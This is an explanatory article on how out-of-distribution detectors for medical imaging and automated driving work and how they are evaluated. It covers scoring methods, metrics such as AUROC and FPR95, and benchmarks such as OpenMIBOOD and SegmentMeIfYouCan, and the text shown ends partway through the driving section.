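# How out-of-distribution detection performs in medical imaging and automated driving

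## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how its success is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when a trained machine learning model receives an input unlike its training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A detector gives each input an OOD score and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold, so that a doctor, a driver or a simpler fallback system can take over. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Such warnings are useful in medical imaging and automated driving because a wrong output in either field can injure someone.

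A bone-age program shows the problem in a hospital setting. Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, tested a free web application that estimates a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the left hand. Its developers had trained it on 12,612 such X-rays, and it had won a 2017 competition of the Radiological Society of North America. Yi and colleagues gave it 50 hand X-rays, then 50 images of each of seven unsuitable kinds: elbow X-rays, chest X-rays, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses. The application returned an age for every single image, in about 1.1 seconds each, and never issued a warning. A flower with a bone age is at least easy to spot. The elbows are more worrying, because the answers looked plausible: the program put the children at 5.2 years on average, when their real average age was 10.3. (The same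 developer also sold a commercial version, which may have had a check that the free one lacked.)

An equivalent example in driving is a moose on the road. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed a picture of a moose to an object detector trained on BDD-100k, a large collection of driving images with labels for things like cars and stop signs. The detector had no category for a moose but assigned it one of its known categories with high confidence.

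### Kinds of shift

Images can depart from the training data in two ways. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the categories stay the same, as with a new scanner, another tissue stain or rain. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines this as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Under semantic shift, the image shows something for which the model has no category, such as a disease absent from the training labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that with an unseen class the model "has no hope of reaching a correct label", whereas the correct label is still available when only the appearance has changed.

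Papers do not always use these terms as defined here. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and label, while *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it for a changed distribution of labels, with unseen classes as the case that OOD detection addresses. Papers also disagree, with more serious consequences, about whether covariate shift counts as OOD at all. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because a decent classifier should handle them. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) want detectors tested on such images, because medical training data are often scarce and it may not be possible to build a model that handles every scanner. Flagging a scan from an unfamiliar machine is therefore an error under *COOkeD*'s rule but a success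 under *OpenMIBOOD*'s.

Researchers also grade shifts by distance, calling inputs that closely resemble the training data near-OOD and those that clearly do not far-OOD. For a model that looks for Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI, Gutbrod and colleagues count brains with stroke lesions as near-OOD and scans of the heart or abdomen as far-OOD. Placing the boundary takes judgement. They also classed CT scans of the same patients, with the same diagnoses, as near-OOD because the classifier could not be expected to work on them, although this is strictly a covariate shift. *COOkeD* defines near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in what they show, and far-OOD data as also differing in how they look.

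In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) also distinguish anomalies from OOD objects. An anomaly is a rare instance of a known category, such as an odd-looking vehicle, while an OOD object belongs to no known category. Their typical examples of OOD objects are lost cargo and wildlife.

### How detectors compute a score

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts driving detectors into confidence-based, reconstruction-based, generative, feature-based and prediction-based families. The medical literature uses much the same ideas, and most work relies on a few scores.

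**Maximum softmax probability.** A classifier's last layer produces one raw value per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Writing fₖ(x) for the logit of class k on input x, the score is the largest of those probabilities:

MSP(x) = maxₖ [ exp(fₖ(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) ]

A low value marks the input as suspicious. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline, but warned that the number is a poor measure of confidence on its own. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. This happens partly because the softmax probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a cat-or-dog classifier that is shown a cactus and must still call it a cat or a dog. The review also shows that confidence can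 be low when the input is familiar. A photo with both a cat and a dog in it can score 50–50 even though the network has found clear evidence of each.

**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the logits before softmax rescales them:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

This is the version with their "temperature" parameter set to 1. Familiar inputs tend to have large logits and therefore low, strongly negative energy, so higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits because it depends only on the differences between them. In an invented example, logits of 10, 2 and 2 give a top probability of 0.999, and so do logits of 6, −2 and −2, but the energies are about −10 and −6. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a photo from the training distribution and an image of a house number from outside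 it have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing softmax confidence with energy reduced the average share wrongly accepted as familiar from 51% to 33%.

Both scores are confidence-based and rely on familiar inputs producing stronger outputs. Gutbrod and colleagues found a case where the opposite happened. Their classifier of surgical instruments, trained on gallbladder operations, averaged 79% confidence when it labeled something a "grasper" in data like its training data. On robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, it averaged 94% for the same label.

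**Distance in feature space.** Just before the logits, a network represents each image as a long list of numbers, its features. A feature-based detector measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector of every class, estimate how the features vary around those means, and take the distance to the nearest class in units of that variation (the Mahalanobis distance). The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test and found that they did not. Their method avoids the assumption by using the distance to the k-th nearest training image, with k set to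 50 in one of their experiments. On the same network, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of unfamiliar images on average, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. Results varied widely with the type of image. The Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of house numbers and 84% of photographs of places.

**Disagreement within an ensemble.** Developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, then compare their outputs on each new image. Training pushes the networks to agree on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, where their answers may differ. A common score is the entropy of the networks' averaged predicted probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Entropy also rises when every network is unsure in the same way, so it does not measure disagreement alone. The networks can also all make the same confident mistake.

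A detector can use **reconstruction error** as its score. A network learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, and the score is the difference between the original and the copy. If the network was trained only on images of healthy brains or empty roads, it should reconstruct a tumour or a lost tyre badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried an early variant that attached a reconstruction component to a classifier, and it beat their softmax baseline on some tasks but not all. The method can miss unfamiliar objects if the network reconstructs them well too.

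Developers can also train the model with stand-in examples of unknown inputs, so that it learns to give them a high OOD score. This is called outlier exposure. For road scenes, Shoeb and colleagues describe a common method of cutting objects out of general photo collections and pasting them into street images. Du and colleagues instead generate artificial outliers in feature space, at the sparsely populated edges of each class. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their network on a very large set of images scraped from the web, the average share of missed inputs dropped from 33% to about 3%. This gain may not carry over to unknowns that look nothing like the stand-ins, and Shoeb and colleagues name overfitting to the stand-ins as the main risk.

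### Thresholds and measures of success

To turn a detector's score into an alarm, someone must choose a threshold. Sun and colleagues set it using only in-distribution data, so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. This requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it means that about one in twenty familiar inputs triggers a false alarm.

At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of OOD inputs the detector flags, and specificity is the share of ID inputs it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, most papers report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,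 and 1 means perfect separation.

AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, or AUPR) does. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which medicine calls the positive predictive value, and recall is another name for sensitivity. A random detector has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positive cases, so an AUPRC of 0.3 may be terrible or very good depending on that share. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence to find the mistakes of their digit classifier, which was wrong on 1.7% of its test images, the AUROC was 0.97 but the AUPRC for the mistakes was 0.48.

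Road researchers rely on AUPRC because their detectors score every pixel, and an unknown obstacle may fill only a tiny part of the image. But when pixels are counted, one large object can outweigh several small ones. Shoeb and colleagues therefore also count whole objects. An obstacle counts as found if the flagged region overlaps it by more than a set amount, and a flagged region that lies mostly outside any obstacle counts as a false alarm.

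FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, needs a warning, because papers define it in opposite directions. Sun, Liu, Gutbrod and their colleagues all set the threshold so that 95% of *ID* inputs pass, and then report the share of OOD inputs that pass too. Their FPR95 is a miss rate. Shoeb and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector finds 95% of *OOD* pixels, and report the share of ID pixels that it wrongly flags. Their FPR95 is a false alarm rate. (Lee and colleagues keep 95% of ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs caught, so for them higher is better.)

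The choice of definition can change how good a detector looks. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one, while the other 10%, the lookalikes, are indistinguishable from familiar inputs. If the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass, 95% of the lookalikes pass too, so the detector misses 9.5% of all unfamiliar inputs. If the threshold is instead set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs, the detector has to flag half of the lookalikes, and it then flags half of the familiar inputs as well. Its FPR95 is therefore 9.5% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

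The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate, meaning how often OOD inputs turn up, so a radiology department can't work it out from these figures alone. Suppose 50 of 10,000 scans are unlike the training data, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It catches about 48 of the 50, but it also flags 10% of the other 9,950, which makes 995 false alarms. Fewer than 5% of the roughly 1,043 alarms are correct, and staff who have to check more than twenty scans to find one OOD scan will probably stop checking.

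On a test set with 5,000 normal and 5,000 abnormal scans, about 90% of the same detector's alarms are correct. When only 50 of 10,000 scans are abnormal, the share of correct alarms depends mainly on specificity. About a third would be correct at 99% specificity, and more than four in five at 99.9%.

### Three questions that people put to a detector

People who install a detector may want to know whether the input differs from the training data, whether the difference affects anything the model uses, or whether the model's output is wrong. Treating these three questions as one causes much confusion.

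Smoke in the operating theatre shows how the first two differ. Gutbrod and colleagues trained their instrument classifier on frames without smoke and tested detectors on frames with it. In many frames with moderate smoke, the smoke was in areas without instruments. The classifier probably encodes little about those areas, and detectors that use its features had trouble telling these frames from smoke-free ones. This is a failure for somebody who wants to know whether the camera picture has changed, but the missed alarm may be harmless for somebody who only wants the instruments named correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues note that the same smoke would probably matter more if the task were recognising organs.

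Detecting wrong outputs is a different task from detecting unusual inputs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel separated the two from the start. Their classifier of small photographs got about 5% of its ordinary test images wrong, with no shift involved. A model may also read a scan from a new machine correctly. Flagging wrong outputs, whether or not the input is unusual, is called failure detection, and a detector can be good at it but mediocre at detecting shift.

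Li and colleagues use this gap to make a much stronger argument, that scores from a classifier trained only on familiar classes do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to assign, and feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual. Neither necessarily matches whether the input is OOD. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so it gave dogs features similar to those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

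They also checked how well any feature-based detector could perform by training a linear classifier on the features of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. Real detectors can't train on the unfamiliar images, but even with this advantage the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder collections. Where the features did contain the necessary information, it was in a few directions among many irrelevant ones. Keeping only the useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one set of unknowns made detection worse on others. Choosing the right directions therefore requires knowing in advance what the unknown images will look like.

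Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That seems a little strong, since they used a linear measure and a nearest-neighbour score is not linear. The scores also often work. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, softmax confidence separated small photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. But the dog example shows why such a result cannot be assumed to hold for another kind of unknown without a new test.

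### Kinds of evidence

Such tests range from experiments that researchers fully control to records over which they have no control. The most controlled tests are assembled benchmarks, in which researchers treat one image collection as familiar and others as unfamiliar, then run many detectors on the mix. Because they know the origin of every image, they can compute every measure above and rank the detectors. However, they also choose the number and kind of unfamiliar images, and a detector may do well merely because two collections differ in cropping or contrast.

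Tests on recorded natural shifts, such as data from another hospital, a rarer disease or a winter night, are closer to practice because nobody designed the difference. If the labels are good, researchers can also use the data to check whether the flagged inputs are the ones the model gets wrong. Researchers still usually choose the proportion of unusual cases, so the share of alarms that are correct is seldom the same in a clinic or on a road.

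Monitoring a stream means checking images in the order they arrive for drift, a change over time in what a deployed model receives. Monitors often check a batch of images at a time, using a two-sample test to judge whether the batch and earlier data come from the same distribution. An alarm for a batch does not identify which patient's scan to distrust. Testing a detector on a stream can measure how long a change goes unnoticed and how often false alarms occur.

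Audits of deployed systems examine a product in routine use, with its real mix of inputs and the staff who have to respond to it. They can show what a detector catches, how much extra checking it creates and whether anyone acts on its warnings, but they usually cover only one product at a few sites.

Official incident records, such as crash reports, recalls and investigators' findings, cover failures that had consequences. They can show that a vehicle met something it could not handle and what happened next. But they rarely include a detector's score, and they leave out trips on which a warning worked or was never needed, so nobody can calculate a sensitivity or false alarm rate from them.

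## Benchmark tests built from medical image collections

In 2020 the organisers of the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge asked research teams to build detectors for abnormal scans, without telling them what the abnormalities would be. *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) explains that a team that knows which abnormality to expect can tune its detector to it, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the detector would handle an unexpected one. The teams trained their detectors on 800 brain MRI scans of healthy young adults and 550 abdominal CT scans of people aged 50 or over who were due for a colonoscopy. The organisers then ran the submitted software on hidden test scans, 688 of the brain and 599 of the abdomen. A separate task was to mark the abnormal pixels in 542 brain scans and 358 abdominal scans.

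The organisers made most of the abnormal scans by altering normal ones. They added tumours, shuffled pixels, blurred whole scans, left out slices and inserted unrelated pictures, such as a gorilla. A few scans showed real but rare conditions. Altered scans come from the same machines as the normal ones, so a detector can't score well just by recognising a different machine. But nobody knows how closely an artificial tumour resembles the unexpected cases a detector would meet in a hospital.

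Every submitted algorithm detected some kinds of abnormality much better than others, and Zimmerer and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were still hard to recommend for clinical practice. The ranking also correlated strongly with performance on a toy test set, so the top algorithms may mostly have been good at finding things that plainly did not belong in the scan.

### Real images in three groups

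Gutbrod and colleagues built OpenMIBOOD (2025) from real images. It combines 14 datasets into three groups, each with one classifier whose training images define what counts as familiar. They tested 24 detectors, all post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained classifier.

| Classifier's task | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides: dividing cell, lookalike or neither | Two other scanners | Six other tumour types from people and dogs, most with another scanner or stain | Cervical cells and breast needle samples, with other stains |
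| Keyhole gallbladder surgery: one of six instruments, or none | Medium smoke; heavy smoke | Other instruments in gallbladder surgery; bowel surgery; robotic kidney surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps; cataract surgery |
| Brain MRI: Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition | T2-weighted scans; a scanner withheld from training | Stroke lesions; brain tumours; CT scans | Heart MRI; abdominal MRI |

The CT scans are the only near-OOD collection that doesn't show something new. Gutbrod and colleagues put them there because they did not expect the classifier to work on them. They kept T2-weighted scans under covariate shift, although these also look very different from the T1-weighted training scans (fluid is bright instead of dark).

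Gutbrod and colleagues' decision not to count T2-weighted scans as near-OOD raised maximum softmax probability's near-OOD average for brain MRI from 0.45 to 0.54. The detector had an AUROC of 0.19 on these scans, which means the classifier was more confident about a T2-weighted scan than about a familiar one in roughly four out of five comparisons.

### Confidence scores close to chance

Across the three groups, maximum softmax probability averaged an AUROC of 0.53 on near-OOD images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed 92% of the near-OOD ones. Energy had clearly beaten softmax confidence in Liu and colleagues' tests on photographs, but here it averaged 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The top seven detectors were all six that use only features, plus ViM, which combines features with logits.

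The table gives near-OOD AUROC for seven of the detectors. Its last column comes from a similar benchmark built around ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI | Medical average | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
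| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SCALE | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

A hospital therefore can't choose a detector from a ranking based on ordinary photographs. SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing the energy, ranked first of the 24 detectors on photographs but tenth on medical images. The many-layer Mahalanobis distance ranked 23rd on photographs but first on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so familiar images form tighter clusters in feature space. Pixel brightness does vary less in their tissue and surgery images (a standard deviation of about 0.15, against 0.23 for ImageNet), but they did not test the explanation further.

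The advantage of feature-based detectors over confidence-based ones also depends on the group. On brain MRI, feature-based detectors averaged 0.92 over all the shifts, and confidence-based ones averaged 0.52. On tissue slides, the averages were closer, at 0.66 and 0.56.

A confidence score can do worse than chance, as energy did in the surgery group. Its AUROC was 0.14 on frames of robotic instruments from pig operations, so it rated a robotic frame as more familiar than a familiar one about six times in seven. The classifier was also more confident in the label "grasper" on the robotic frames than on familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of most robotic frames lay close to those of graspers. They suspect that the classifier uses this label for any instrument that does not clearly belong to another class.

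Not every distance measure in feature space solves this problem. On the same frames, the nearest-neighbour score reached only 0.41, presumably because the frames were close to training images of graspers. The one-layer Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the features' normal variation, reached 0.95.

In the surgery group, 19 of the 24 detectors did worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images, even though far-OOD images should be easier to detect. The polyp images may partly explain this. Only 10 of the 1,000 contain an instrument, and "no instrument" is one of the classifier's labels, so a confident "no instrument" is usually correct. The benchmark still counts it as an error if the detector accepts the image. That scoring is fair for a detector meant to stop the model running on the wrong kind of operation, but less so for one meant to catch wrong answers.

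### Why the top detector needs care

The many-layer Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues also proposed, measures how far an image lies from the training data at every layer of the network and adds up the distances, with a weight for each layer. Gutbrod and colleagues found the weights by logistic regression on validation images that included both familiar examples and OOD examples from the same collections as the near-OOD test images. The other detectors used these validation images to choose at most one or two settings, such as the number of neighbours. A hospital that doesn't know what its next unusual image will look like can't fit weights this way, and Gutbrod and colleagues mark the result as potentially misleading.

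On the tissue slides, the detector appears to respond more to scanner and stain than to tumour type. Five of the seven near-OOD collections differ from the training slides in scanner or stain as well as tumour type, and the detector reached an AUROC of about 0.99 or more on each. The other two, domains 5 and 7, contain different tumours but come from the same institute as the training slides, with the same scanner and staining protocol. On these, its AUROC was 0.72 and 0.74, and Gutbrod and colleagues report that it missed 84% and 87% of the images. On slides that differed mainly in scanner, it scored 0.99.

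This detector mostly responds to changes in appearance. Gutbrod and colleagues note that it is the only one of the four best detectors that uses the network's early layers, which encode simple properties such as edges and colours. It could warn a laboratory about an unfamiliar scanner, but it is much less useful for noticing a tumour type that the classifier has never seen if the slide otherwise looks normal.

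No other detector solves that problem either. The next best AUROC was 0.64 on domain 5 and 0.60 on domain 7. In the surgery group, the top detector also had an AUROC of only 0.46 on medium smoke, a shift missing from the examples used to fit its weights.

### Too few familiar images to estimate alarm rates

Comparisons like these can show which detector is stronger on a known shift, but not how many of its alarms would be correct in a clinic, where the mix of images is very different. On average, each shifted or OOD collection is 24 times as large as the familiar test set for tissue slides, 59 times for surgery and 3 times for brain MRI. Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge that clinical systems mostly receive familiar images. For one collection of gallbladder operations with other instruments, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.62 but an AUPRC of more than 0.99, with OOD images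 as the positive class. Nearly all its alarms were correct because nearly all the images were OOD.

The usual threshold, which flags 5% of images that resemble the training data, also raises too many false alarms for routine use. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, 50 of them unlike the training data, only about one in eleven alarms would be correct even if the detector caught all 50.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but OpenMIBOOD has too few familiar images to measure how well it would work. The test sets contain 251 familiar tissue images, 427 surgical frames and 181 brain scans. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the 251 tissue images, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger, because the tissue images come from five slides and the surgical frames all come from one operation. If that operation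 looked unusual, it would affect every detector's result in the surgery group.

### How the colour of ink changes detection

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a small unfamiliar object was often easier to detect when it looked like the part of the image that the classifier relies on. This was an exception to researchers' usual assumption that an image is easier to detect the less it resembles the training data. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players dressed in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

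One study's main tests used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions on images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on images that contained ink or a chart. To compare colours, they labelled 11,355 images by hand, including some of metal nuts and pills from an industrial inspection collection. The lesions are reddish brown on average, so red ink resembles them and green, purple or black ink does not. When the colour was unlike the lesion's, AUROC fell by an average of 0.071 for feature-based detectors and 0.015 for confidence-based ones.

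An experiment on chest X-rays gives better evidence about the cause. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, with a difference in AUROC of about 6%. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifiers, it detected dark squares better, by about 4%. Only the hearts had changed, so the brightness of the squares alone can't explain the result.

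The average loss on skin images is less certain, because most of it comes from ink and few images have red ink alone. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists only 22 such images, against 1,481 with purple ink and 839 with black. For the nearest-neighbour score, AUROC fell from 0.86 on red ink to 0.70 on the other colours. On colour charts, for which there are many more images, it fell only from 0.913 to 0.906. The average loss on charts over all 17 feature-based detectors was about 0.02. When the charts were digitally recoloured, the gap for the nearest-neighbour score was somewhat larger, about 0.03. The effect is probably real, but its usual size may be closer to the figures for charts.

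Anthony and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each kind of artefact, which requires knowing in advance which artefacts will appear. With features from some layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

These results also complicate OpenMIBOOD's finding that feature-based detectors lead. For colour charts unlike the lesions, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.95, while softmax confidence scored less than 0.6. For ink unlike the lesions, softmax confidence did better, with 0.69 against 0.64 for the Mahalanobis distance. Both tests use the same kind of classifier and the same collection of skin images, but which detector does better depends on whether the images contain colour charts or ink. Failing to detect ink also matters in practice, because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by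 9 on those with black ink.

Anthony and colleagues trace the problem to the way many feature-based detectors give less weight to directions in feature space along which the training images vary a lot. Changes in an artefact's colour tended to lie along those directions (a correlation of 0.47), so the detectors were less sensitive to them. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. They had identified these directions on colour charts and then tested the change on ink, so the remedy carried over to another artefact, though both came from the same collection. Randomly varying the colours during training was less reliable. It helped some detectors and harmed others, and a strong version reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

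### Detectors that go beyond the classifier's features

Most detectors keep only a summary of the training data, such as class averages, and an unusual detail may not show up in it. The data themselves often can't leave the company or hospital that holds them. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use the data without moving them.

For each new image, their method trains a small network to distinguish that image from the training images. If this is easy, the image probably contains something unfamiliar. The hospital trains one copy of the network on its single image, while the developer trains another on the original data. They then merge the two copies, giving the developer's a weight of 0.8, and repeat the process. They exchange only the network's parameters and, in the main version, the class the original classifier predicted, so that the developer can compare the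 image with others of that class. The score is the number of rounds until the merged network reliably recognises the new image and correctly rejects at least 85% of the training images. A low score suggests that the image is OOD.

Wagner and colleagues tested this method on 12 detection tasks. On the three that involved artefacts, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 for pacemakers in chest X-rays, 0.88 for rulers in skin images and 0.67 for text on breast ultrasound. The average was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method and 0.63 for the one-layer Mahalanobis distance. At the usual threshold, the method still missed 56% of the images with artefacts.

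The other nine tasks used OpenMIBOOD's tissue slides. The new method's average AUROC was 0.98 for far-OOD images and 0.69 for near-OOD images, the best near-OOD result in the comparison. The comparison left out the many-layer Mahalanobis distance, which had scored 0.92 on the same near-OOD collections with the help of OOD examples. On domain 5, which has a new tumour type but the same scanner and stain, the new method reached only 0.61, slightly below the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, despite its direct access to the training data.

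The method also takes 40 seconds to 4 minutes per image, and the developer has to take part in every check. That might be acceptable for a scan that a radiologist will read later, but not for live video from an operation.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector whose main advantage is speed. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Earlier detectors of this type mostly relied on reconstruction error, which took many steps to compute. This detector skips the reconstruction and adds noise in just five steps. At each step, the network estimates the direction back towards less noisy, more typical images. The score combines the sum of these directions with how much they change from step to step. The detector takes 55 milliseconds per image, against 940 for the reconstruction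 method Abdi and colleagues compared it with.

The method was tested on six collections, including blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Near-OOD images came from the same collection as the training images but belonged to classes left out of training, often diseased cases when the model had been trained on healthy ones. Using the same collection makes a detector less likely to succeed just by recognising a different scanner, which was the main problem with OpenMIBOOD's top result. Near-OOD AUROC averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.65 to 0.92 between collections. Far-OOD images came from the other collections, and AUROC for these averaged 0.94. When the model was trained on COVID-19 X-rays, however, far-OOD AUROC was only 0.71, well below the near-OOD figure of 0.89 for the same collection.

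The diffusion model's results depended heavily on its training data. A model trained on a large set of tissue images reached 0.90 on unfamiliar blood cells, about the same as one trained on blood cells themselves (0.89). A model trained on ImageNet photographs reached 0.60 on the blood cells and 0.46 on pneumonia X-rays. Adding more kinds of medical image did not help, as a model trained on all the colour collections combined reached 0.78 on blood cells.

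## Benchmark tests of finding unknown obstacles on the road

Most of the medical detectors above give one score to a whole image. A single score is of little use on the road, because an image with a lost tyre is still mostly ordinary street and the car must locate the tyre. Researchers therefore score every pixel, which they call OOD segmentation.

### From pixel scores to obstacles

A segmentation network first assigns every pixel of a camera image to a known category. Researchers usually train it on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with 19 categories such as road, car and bicycle. A detector then gives each pixel an OOD score. The simplest detectors take a score designed for whole images, such as softmax confidence, and compute it pixel by pixel. Software flags the pixels whose scores cross a threshold and joins touching ones into regions, each of which counts as one suspected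 obstacle.

Counting pixels can heavily favour large obstacles. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test whose obstacles range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, so the largest counts as much as 4,300 of the smallest. If a road has one obstacle of 10,000 pixels and nine of 50 pixels each, a detector that finds only the large one finds 96% of the obstacle pixels but 10% of the obstacles.

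To count whole objects, Chan and colleagues take the flagged regions that touch an obstacle, and divide the number of pixels that the obstacle and the regions share by the number in either. The obstacle counts as found if the result exceeds a set overlap, such as 0.5. A flagged region is a false alarm if no more than that same fraction of it lies on obstacles. The F1 score combines the counts:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

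The benchmark averages the F1 score over overlap thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. Every obstacle has the same weight, whatever its size, and a score of 1 means that the detector found them all without a false alarm. Lower scores are harder to interpret because they combine misses and false alarms. With 388 obstacles, an F1 of 0.57 could mean that the detector missed about 230 and raised no false alarms, or that it found them all and raised about 580. The measure is also strict, since an obstacle with only a fifth of its pixels flagged counts as missed, although that might be enough to make a car slow down.

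Two neighbouring obstacles inside one flagged region can both count as found, which suits a car that has to avoid both. RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) adds labels for individual objects, for people who need to tell them apart.

### Two tests with real obstacles

The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 images with 388 obstacles of 31 types, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues placed the objects on asphalt, gravel and brick roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed them at various distances. Some scenes are at night or in snow. The labels are secret so nobody can tune a detector to them. Chan and colleagues also took 85 images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of the main results because they differ too much from the training data.

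LostAndFound is an older collection of small hazards on German streets, filmed in clear weather with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. It includes children and bicycles as unknown objects, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images, so Chan and colleagues removed the scenes that contain them. The resulting set, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 images and 1,709 obstacle instances. The images show only seven types of object in 12 scenes, and many are nearly identical video frames.

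Both tests score only the road and the obstacles on it. Shoeb and colleagues point out that test scenes are simpler than real streets, largely because they have to be safe to record, and that they still lack moving or partly hidden obstacles. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) proposes a benchmark, ComsAmy, with more kinds of weather, scene and object.

The same papers often use two other collections. RoadAnomaly has 60 internet images of things like animals and rocks, and Chan and colleagues expanded it into a 100-image anomaly track, where the unknown object can be anywhere in the picture. *Fishyscapes* (2019) has one part with objects overlaid on Cityscapes images and another with relabelled LostAndFound images. Shoeb and colleagues leave RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes out of their comparison. The overlaid objects resemble the artificial ones that many detectors train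 on, and RoadAnomaly's camera positions are often unrealistic for a car.

### The same detectors on both tests

One of the leading detectors, RbA, looks for pixels that every known category rejects. It uses a network called Mask2Former, which proposes a set of masks (candidate regions) and gives each mask a probability for every category. Adding up the masks that cover pixel x, weighted by their probabilities for category k, gives that category's support, qₖ(x). The score is:

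RbA(x) = −Σₖ tanh(qₖ(x))

It is close to zero, its highest value, when no known category claims the pixel.

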